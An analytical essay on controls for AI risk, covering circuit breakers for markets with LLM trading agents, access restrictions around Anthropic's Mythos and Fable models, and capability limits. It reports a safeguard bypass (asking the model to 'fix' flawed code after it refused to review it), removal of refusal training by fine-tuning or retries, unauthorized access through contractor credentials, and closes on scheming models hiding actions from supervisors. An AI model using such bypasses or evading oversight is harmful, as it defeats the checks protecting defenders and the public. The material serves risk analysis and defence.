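On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to an update of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one server, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched that program on. The program should have stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never retested the program. The server made 4 million trades to fill 212 customer orders and left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted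 positions.

Probably nobody would have put that sequence on a list of hazards, but a limit on the size of the positions would have contained it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but no software connected the limit to the flow of orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits or raise an alarm. At that morning's average speed, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second, so only software could have enforced the limit. If it had, and the loss had stayed in the same proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

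Without an automatic stop, how long the failure lasted depended on how fast people could diagnose it. In one of their failed first attempts to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old program there too.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. It fixed that fault without checking whether other faults could also send bad orders, and the SEC criticized it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". Learning from small failures works only if people draw a general enough lesson.

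Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. A capital threshold also would not have protected everyone affected. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's orders made up over half of the trading, and other investors bought or sold at those prices. A limit on Knight's positions would have reduced this harm, but the rule bases its threshold on what the broker can afford to lose.

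### Setting the threshold for a market-wide halt

The market-wide halts date from 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6 percent in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, describes their history. The halts first stopped trading in October 1997, for half an hour after a fall of about 4.5 percent and then for the rest of the day when the fall reached about 7 percent. Regulators and the industry decided that neither fall had justified a halt, and the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent.

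In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones fell about 9 percent in 13 minutes and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for a single penny, but the market-wide halt did not start because the fall never reached 10 percent. In 2012, the exchanges lowered the thresholds to the present 7, 13 and 20 percent. A market-wide halt can start without anyone knowing what caused a fall, but whoever sets the threshold needs a good idea of which falls are dangerous, and the exchanges have revised theirs after each bad experience.

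A much smaller breaker seems to have worked in 2010. A fund manager's program was selling E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it sold about 35,000 of them in 13 minutes, until the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover. IFM (2011), a financial education body, explains that the software looks for moments when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sales at ever lower prices. The pause coincided exactly with the contract's low for the day, which suggests it helped, though one event can't show what would have happened without it.

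The current circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 reached 7 percent below the previous close. The index then fell further after trading resumed, to lows between 8.0 and 12.2 percent below that close. The halts delayed the fall without capping it, as one would expect when investors have real bad news to absorb. Only the 20 percent threshold could cap a day's fall, and prices could start falling again the next morning.

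The MWCB Working Group, through which the exchanges assessed their own mechanism, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, since second-to-second price swings subsided after trading reopened. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices widened immediately after reopening, but that the halts attracted buyers for the stocks that had fallen most.

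### The magnet effect

People who expect a limit may change what they do before it takes effect. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before they can't, and their sales push the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. If it is strong, a circuit breaker makes the event it guards against more likely.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find a magnet effect in a mathematical model of a market. As the price nears the threshold for a halt, it swings more sharply and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the price limits on individual stocks grew six-fold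 as the market index came within 3 percent of triggering a market-wide halt.

In the best-known case, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent move. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the breaker ended trading on January 7 half an hour into the morning. The regulator suspended it that evening and said it had amplified volatility. Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* reports that a spokesman for the regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good.

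The evidence from March 2020 points the other way. The MWCB Working Group notes that on March 11 the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and that the lows after the four halts had no particular connection to the next threshold. But this evidence comes from only five days, and the low on March 16 was less than one point from the 13 percent threshold. WFE, the exchanges' international trade group, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts.

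The distance between thresholds may explain some of the disagreement. In China, after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would leave traders unable to sell until the next day. The US thresholds were also close together in 1997, and people at the time suspected that this had added to the selling after the first halt. They are now at least six percentage points apart. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts based on the price's volatility instead of how far it has fallen, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

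Parties have a reason to rush before a stop only if many of them share the stop. A payment agent with its own allowance of $500 a day has no reason to hurry, because other agents can't use up that allowance. If one breaker halts all the agents together, each agent that can predict the halt has a reason to act first.

### A market of AI agents

AI agents could trigger such events themselves, since many of them run on the same few models and read the same news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 published designs for stock-trading AI agents. No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer. None of the seven designs with published code enforces limits on losses or holdings independently of the model. Their project, FARSIGHT, then measured what the missing limits might cost.

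The researchers first tested how three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) managed 300 shares of one company. Each model made 324 decisions, half of them after an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. Almost every sale covered the whole holding. Without the headline, DeepSeek often sold after large price falls if it had already lost money, while Luna didn't trade at all.

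All three models also sold everything when given a copy of a real hoax, the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 2000. Gemini usually recognized a famous false tweet from 2013 about an attack on Barack Obama, but when the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96 percent of cases.

Wang and Saxena then placed up to 800 agents with these habits in a simulated market for one $100 stock. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The market also had "value traders", who bought whenever the price dropped below $100 and bought more the further it dropped.

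With no agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1 percent. It caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92 percent of runs with 200. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run with every model tested, and the price fell by an average of about 9.6 percent at its lowest point. The attacker didn't need to break into any agent and could have profited by betting on the fall beforehand.

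The second danger arose without an attacker. In a separate test, sellers other than the agents caused a 9.2 percent crash like the one in 2010. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3 percent because they sold as the price fell. Gemini agents deepened it to 10.8 percent, and Luna agents had no effect.

### Why speed was most of the harm

The simulated market makes it possible to see what a rate limit would do. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Steady selling at *r* shares a second therefore pushes the price down until they buy just as fast:

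> fall in dollars ≈ *r* / 80

In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a price fall of $2.50, and the price in the simulation fell 2.6 percent. The 9.2 percent crash came from selling 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second, for which the formula gives a fall of $9.17.

The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them, the same number as the first program sold. Each agent sold its whole holding in a single order, all within four minutes, so the sales came in bursts that the value traders couldn't absorb. The price fell by 9.6 percent instead of 2.6. Slowing the sales would therefore have reduced the total harm as well as delaying it, because the market recovers between sales. A stolen database doesn't recover in this way, so slowing a leak that nobody stops only delays the loss.

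A limit on each agent still wouldn't have been enough. When Wang and Saxena made each agent spread its sale over four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer crashed the market, but 400 did in every run. The threshold also rose when the agents were less synchronized. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of runs, but 600 did so in 97 percent. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That many agents is about 1 percent of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026.

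### Why the exchange pause did not start

Wang and Saxena added the Limit Up-Limit Down pause to the simulation and ran the fake headline 300 times with 200 or 400 agents. The pause never started. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2 percent.

The rule compares the price with its average over the last five minutes, and a fall that takes several minutes lowers that average too. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the average ends at $96.80. The band is 5 percent below that, at $91.96, so the price never reaches it. If the price had dropped to $92 within one minute, the average would still have been $99.20 and the band would have stopped the fall at about $94.

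The market-wide halt wouldn't have helped either, because it reacts to an index of 500 companies, and a crash in one of them barely moves the index. In the 9.2 percent crash that other sellers started, the price fell faster and the exchange pause took effect about twice per run. As the table shows, these pauses reduced the damage from the 400 agents but didn't eliminate it.

| Controls on 400 DeepSeek agents | Average deepest fall after the fake headline | Average deepest fall in the 2010-style crash |
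|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source needed for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard loss limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source for news, a safeguard against one specific hazard, prevented the headline crash but had no effect on the crash in which agents were reacting to prices. The two generic controls, hard limits and a freeze, worked against both. The hard limits stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 percent of a full holding, or about $900. The freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes, without input from the language model, whenever the price fell unusually fast for a calm market.

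The freeze was effective largely because its threshold was so tight. In the simulation, a fall of less than 25 cents within a minute was enough to trigger it, compared with several dollars for the exchange's band. The tight threshold also caused false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the freeze stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. That matters little in a simulation, but stopping ordinary business twice an hour would be expensive for many companies.

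### Halting an agent or selling its position

Investors often limit losses with a stop-loss order, which sells a holding automatically once the price falls to a set level. Wang and Saxena tried this in place of the hard limit, with the same 3 percent threshold. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half. The first automatic sales lowered the price, which triggered more agents' stop-losses and further sales. The freeze didn't prevent this in the 2010-style crash, because the stop-losses bypassed it. The five-second pause in 2010 was designed to interrupt this kind of chain.

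A safeguard that takes an action, such as selling or deleting, can spread harm when many systems take that action at once. For example, an agent that sells a falling asset instead of halting pushes the price down further for everyone else who holds it. Knight's attempted repair also made things worse, although only one firm was involved.

Halting has a cost, since the investor keeps the shares. Wang and Saxena tested a case where the bad news is true and the company loses 8 percent of its value. Without controls, the agents' sales pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

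This result is less general than it sounds, because the simulated value traders always know what the stock is worth and always buy. If a real company were going bankrupt, a halted agent could leave its investor holding worthless shares. The models' trading habits are also based on only nine answers per situation. The headline crash did recur in all five runs when 400 agents traded in the simulated market with Luna making each decision live.

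### Breakers for economies of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose similar breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) for markets where AI agents hire and pay one another. Software would watch for warning signs such as a jump in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources. The first response would be local, such as higher fees or slower service for the busiest agents. The last would be to pause all non-essential activity.

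After a pause, the market would resume full operation only once somebody had identified the type of anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. On this point the proposal is stronger than the stock market's rules, which restart trading after 15 minutes whether or not anyone understands the fall. Halting trading until the anomaly is explained can cap how long an episode lasts, but it also makes everyone who relies on the agents wait, and an attacker could trigger a halt to cause disruption.

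Tomašev and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds, and FARSIGHT shows that the choice matters a lot. For example, a trigger based on unusually high activity by individual agents would have missed the headline crash, in which each agent placed a single order. Tomašev and colleagues do suggest hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents so that they can't game it, which should also weaken any magnet effect.

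They also propose a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modeled on financial transaction taxes, though they acknowledge that it has downsides. The tax discourages harm that requires volume, since a charge of a tenth of a cent would make 10 million spam messages cost $10,000, but someone who needs only one fraudulent message would hardly notice it.

They also suggest slowing down interactions between agents in an emergency. For payments, an operator could make a delay permanent by holding each one for a fixed time before releasing it. If the operator can cancel everything still on hold when it stops the agents, the inequality becomes:

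> total harm ≤ permitted harm per day × (days until someone stops it − days on hold) × number of systems

If the hold is at least as long as the time until someone stops the agents, no money leaves. With the 10,000 payment agents and a three-day stop, a one-day hold cuts the maximum loss from $15 million to $10 million, and a three-day hold cuts it to zero. This works only if someone can spot the problem while the payments are on hold. If the first sign is a customer complaining about missing money, the hold delays the complaint too, and the maximum loss is $15 million again.

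Somebody must also have the power to stop all the systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can reach. A company can freeze its own agents, and a marketplace can freeze its members' agents under agreed rules, but on the open internet nobody has authority over all the agents. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the danger to markets depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how alike and tightly connected they are. FARSIGHT only partly supports this. Mixing the three models reduced the 2010-style crash with 400 agents from 17.3 to 12.8 percent, but the fake headline still crashed the market every time.

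### What the limits cap

A rate limit on its own caps speed, which is why NVIDIA scores it under speed of onset. Speed isn't one of the five components of risk. The limit caps how much severity or how many exposed people can be added per day, but it doesn't limit the number of days. It also technically caps likelihood, since an agent that can act 100 times a day can't cause more than 100 harmful events a day, but that cap is usually too high to be useful. It has no effect on reversibility unless it includes a hold during which someone can cancel the action.

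Rate limits cap total harm when the allowance is measured in units of harm and covers all the systems together, and when either it never refills or someone is guaranteed to stop the systems by a set time. The $200 payment card in the earlier example meets these conditions for financial losses if nobody tops it up. The limits on the 10,000 payment agents meet them only if the company really can stop the agents within three days.

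A circuit breaker can supply that stop. It caps the duration of an episode if its trigger responds to the harm and the halt lasts until somebody has dealt with the cause. The simulated exchange pause failed the first condition after the fake headline, and the real market-wide halts of March 2020 weren't designed to meet the second. If a harm, such as a slow leak of medical records, doesn't change any number the breaker measures, the breaker doesn't cap it.

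## Does restricting access reduce exposed users, malicious actors, or neither?

A rate limit slows a system down whoever is using it, whereas an access restriction works by keeping some people out. Supporters usually say that restricting access limits exposure, but discussions of access tend to mix up three groups of people:

- Users are the people who use the model.
- Misusers are the people who would do harm with the model and can get at it, with or without permission.
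- Bystanders are the people whom the model can harm although they never touch it, such as a patient whose medical records a criminal steals with its help.

A developer can count its users and limit their number, but it can only estimate the number of misusers, since they don't identify themselves when they sign up. The exposed population in the risk formula includes both users and bystanders, and bystanders may include everyone who depends on a bank, a power company or a web browser. Cutting users from 100 million to 500 may therefore leave the exposed population almost unchanged.

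### Four ways to restrict access

In a vetted-partner release, the developer gives the model only to organizations it has approved. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from the public in April 2026. Identity checks admit anyone who can prove who they are and sometimes what they do for a living. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, exempts security professionals doing legitimate work from some safeguards against hacking. Regional bans exclude people by country or nationality. A developer can also withhold the model's weights (its parameters), so that people can use the model on the developer's servers but can't download it.

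| Restriction | Users | Misusers | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Only staff of approved organizations | Far fewer, but not necessarily none | No direct effect |
| Identity checks | Slightly fewer | Fewer, mainly those afraid of being traced | No direct effect |
| Regional bans | Often far fewer | Fewer only if the ban covers them and they can't get around it | No direct effect |
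| Withheld weights | No change if the public can use the hosted model | Fewer who can remove the safeguards | No direct effect |

Identity checks work mostly by deterrence. A fraudster who shows their own passport is easier to arrest, and the developer can recognize them after a ban, but one who uses a stolen passport avoids both problems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes registration and usage-record requirements that get stricter as models become more capable, so that an identifiable person is accountable for each use.

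A regional ban reduces misuse only to the extent that nationality predicts misuse. A criminal in a permitted country can attack a hospital anywhere, and a criminal in a banned country may be able to buy access from someone in a permitted country.

### The arithmetic of vetting

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is malicious or has an account that a malicious person controls. If a developer approves *n* people independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>.

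| People with access | Expected number malicious or compromised | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 200 million | 20,000 | practically 100% |

The benefit of cutting users from 200 million to 50,000 depends on the harm. For email fraud, total harm grows roughly with the number of fraudsters, so cutting them from 20,000 to an expected 5 greatly reduces it. For a self-spreading program that shuts down hospitals, one misuser may be enough. The chance of having at least one falls only from nearly 100 percent to 99.3 percent, and the attack would be as severe as before.

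Better vetting reduces the chance of approving a malicious actor, but it has to be very good to make that chance small. If checks removed nine in ten malicious applicants, there would still be a 39 percent chance of at least one among 50,000 approved people. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require a rate of about one malicious actor per million approved people.

Not every malicious person has the skill to cause a disaster, which lowers the risk. If only one in ten does, the chance for a group of 50,000 people falls from 99 percent to 39 percent. But a program for security experts selects for that skill, so the skilled share of its malicious users is probably higher than among the general public.

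The risk depends on how many people have access, but developers usually announce the number of organizations. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. If each partner let 100 employees use it, 5,000 people had access. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). At 100 people each, the 200 organizations would give 20,000 people access and raise the chance of at least one bad case to 86 percent. Capping accounts per partner would therefore lower the risk as much as shortening the list of partners.

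### The first day of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that, despite the list of approved partners, a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and had used it regularly in the two weeks since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

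One member of the forum reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, and guessed where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond that vendor.

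The vetting formula counts approved people, but in the Mythos leak outsiders got in through a supplier. David Lindner, a security chief interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but this is a guess. One forum member had a contractor's login, an advantage that other outsiders may lack.

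Nobody has reported any harm from this access. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. If so, fear of monitoring limited the harm after the partner list failed to keep the group out. Monitoring was possible only because the model ran on computers Anthropic could watch.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees and did not detail the security concern.

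Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer worldwide. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The ban on foreigners therefore also cut off Americans, including those who used the models to defend their systems.

The trigger was a method Amazon researchers found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable refused when the researchers gave it flawed code and asked for a security review, but repaired the code when they asked it to fix it. To repair a flaw the model has to find it, so an attacker could use the answers too. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the findings at Anthropic's request, argued that nobody could close this gap without making the model less useful for defense.

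About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. They wrote that Anthropic's strongest models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could do similar work. The objection matters because keeping people away from a model prevents only the harm that they couldn't do without it:

> harm prevented ≈ misusers kept out × (harm each does with the model − harm each does with the best alternative)

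If a restriction keeps out 20 criminals who could each break into 12 companies a year with the model and 10 with the best tool they can still get, it prevents 40 of 240 break-ins a year. If each of them could break into 100 companies a year with the model, the same restriction prevents 1,800 of 2,000.

The difference was close to zero for the method that prompted the order. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the letter's signatories agreed.

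The case is different for Mythos models without safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks on computer networks. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that government tests found flaws in classified systems. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the AISI tests measure whether a model can complete a long chain of steps. The letter was probably right about Fable 5 and is weaker evidence about Mythos 5.

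The government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers.

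### How long the delay lasts

Restricting a model stops mattering once misusers can get an equally good one elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most important alternative, because anyone can run them without a developer watching. The time they take to match the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, is therefore a rough measure of how long withholding weights helps.

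In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, researchers at the institute estimate this lag by comparing test scores. The British institute made its own comparison for hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | All abilities | About 3 months |
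| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | All abilities | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. It narrowed in the British measurements but grew by a month in Epoch AI's overall figure. Epoch AI's four-month lag equals 8 points on its index of abilities, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a few months can mean a large difference in what a model can do.

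AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so the test is weak evidence of whether an attack would succeed against a well-protected company. An assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

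If the four-to-seven-month lag held for Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection because its tests cover the capabilities open models had copied by July, not the unusually large jump that came with Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months.

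The delay is shorter or zero for some misusers, because anyone who steals a login or bypasses the safeguards can misuse a closed model on the day of its release. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI models, most of them closed.

When open models catch up, misuse may also become cheaper. AISI compared what two models cost on short tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. A criminal with $1,000 could attempt 80 such tasks with Claude and about 3,570 with DeepSeek.

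### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, slow down a suspicious account, ban a user, improve the safeguards for everybody at once and withdraw the model. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses all of these powers over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, neither the June 12 directive nor the new filter would have affected the copies already made.

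Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some of this protection can travel with the weights, but users can remove or bypass it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid this training in a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals without retraining the model, by trying again a few times. Safety tests before release therefore provide little evidence about the versions people later make, since nobody has to test those before using them.

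Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20 through a service that lets customers train their own version. Toh and Jain acknowledge such attacks but say the provider can detect them and cut the customer off. They are right that it can, but this depends on the provider monitoring how its models are used, and the forum's two weeks with Mythos Preview show that this isn't guaranteed.

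Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who finds a problem after publishing has no way to act on it. This is a reason to wait when the risks are unclear, even though the developer may lose six months without finding a problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, notes, however, that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing and expertise, so their misuse is mostly a concern with well-funded groups.

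### What defenders did with the time

The best argument for restricting access is that a few months are enough to repair the software that attackers would target. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in about a month the company's partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Those repairs protect people who will never use Mythos. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Vetted access can therefore reduce the number of exposed bystanders, but only through the repairs approved users make.

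Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14 percent). Many reports were only weeks old, and the usual deadline is 90 days, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

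Few findings had been fixed after almost five months. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. Even at the dashboard's rate of about 84 fixes a month, a seven-month delay would allow about 590 fixes, less than a quarter of the findings already in the ledger.

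Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, and the comparison is too harsh. The ledger appears to leave out flaws that partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own products. Claude also rated over 90 percent of the findings as high or critical, but maintainers rated only about half that way, so the backlog contains fewer dangerous flaws than it seems to.

A fix also protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The months gained by restricting access therefore help most with software that updates itself quickly, and much less with a hospital's old equipment.

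### Who loses when access is narrow

Opponents of restriction have a strong argument that it excludes most of the defenders who need access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced hacking tools for defense, but by June it had approved about 200 organizations. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program was unlikely to be among them. Approving 200,000 people would help far more defenders, but at the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 it would also let in about 20 bad cases.

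Open-weight models avoid this trade-off for defenders, who can run them without permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief, Clem Delangue, expects such models to stop millions more attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has many skilled engineers and most hospitals don't.

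The other objection concerns power. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Countries that can't train their own models must either download one or depend on a foreign company. The June directive is good evidence for Gomes's worry, because one government, with a single letter, had two models switched off for customers everywhere within hours. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn this way, which protects legitimate users but also makes the model dangerous when someone misuses it.

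Gomes also argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people toward unsupervised ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In a Gartner survey of 302 security leaders, 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their company had prohibited. This suggests that people get around bans, but employees seeking help with ordinary work aren't the people that restrictions on hacking tools are meant to stop. It is harder to tell whether determined attackers would have used the monitored model at all.

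### A cap on users, a reduction in misusers

Access restrictions are certain to limit only the number of authorized users, and some people used Mythos Preview without authorization. Restrictions also reduce the number of malicious users, sometimes by a factor of thousands, which makes harms that require many of them less likely. They do much less to prevent harm that one skilled person can cause, and they don't limit its severity. Bystanders remain as exposed as before unless someone uses the delay to fix the systems the model could attack.

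Withholding the weights is the most useful of the four restrictions because the developer keeps the power to monitor, ban and withdraw. The benefit is a delay of perhaps four to seven months, and defenders of open-source software seem to need longer, judging by the repair figures. Vetting is worthwhile when a model can do something that others can't and the number of people, not just organizations, stays in the hundreds. The June directive met neither condition for Fable 5, since the method at issue worked on weaker models and the order cut off every user to exclude some. A better-targeted order would have covered only the version with fewer safeguards and required a check that Anthropic could carry out.

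## Which components do capability limits bound?

A capability limit applies to the model itself and holds whoever is using it, whereas access restrictions keep people away from the model. It also differs from a permission limit, which doesn't change an agent's skills. For example, an agent that could forge an invoice but has no accounting login is under a permission limit, while one that has the login but can't produce a convincing invoice lacks a capability.

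A developer can limit capability by training a model with less computing power, by leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data, or by not building models above a chosen level of general ability. Leaving out a subject is only partly generic, because a developer who removes virology has already identified biological weapons as a hazard. A developer can limit computing power or general ability without identifying hazards first, because a weaker model is worse at almost everything, including harmful things that nobody has thought of.

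### The inability argument

In safety cases, developers use capability limits to make an inability argument, which holds that a system can't cause a certain harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. Google DeepMind published one about scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could both hide its actions as well as the most skilled people and understand its own situation at a basic level, such as knowing that it is an AI under supervision. DeepMind concluded from its tests that the model lacked at least one of these abilities and so couldn't cause severe harm by scheming.

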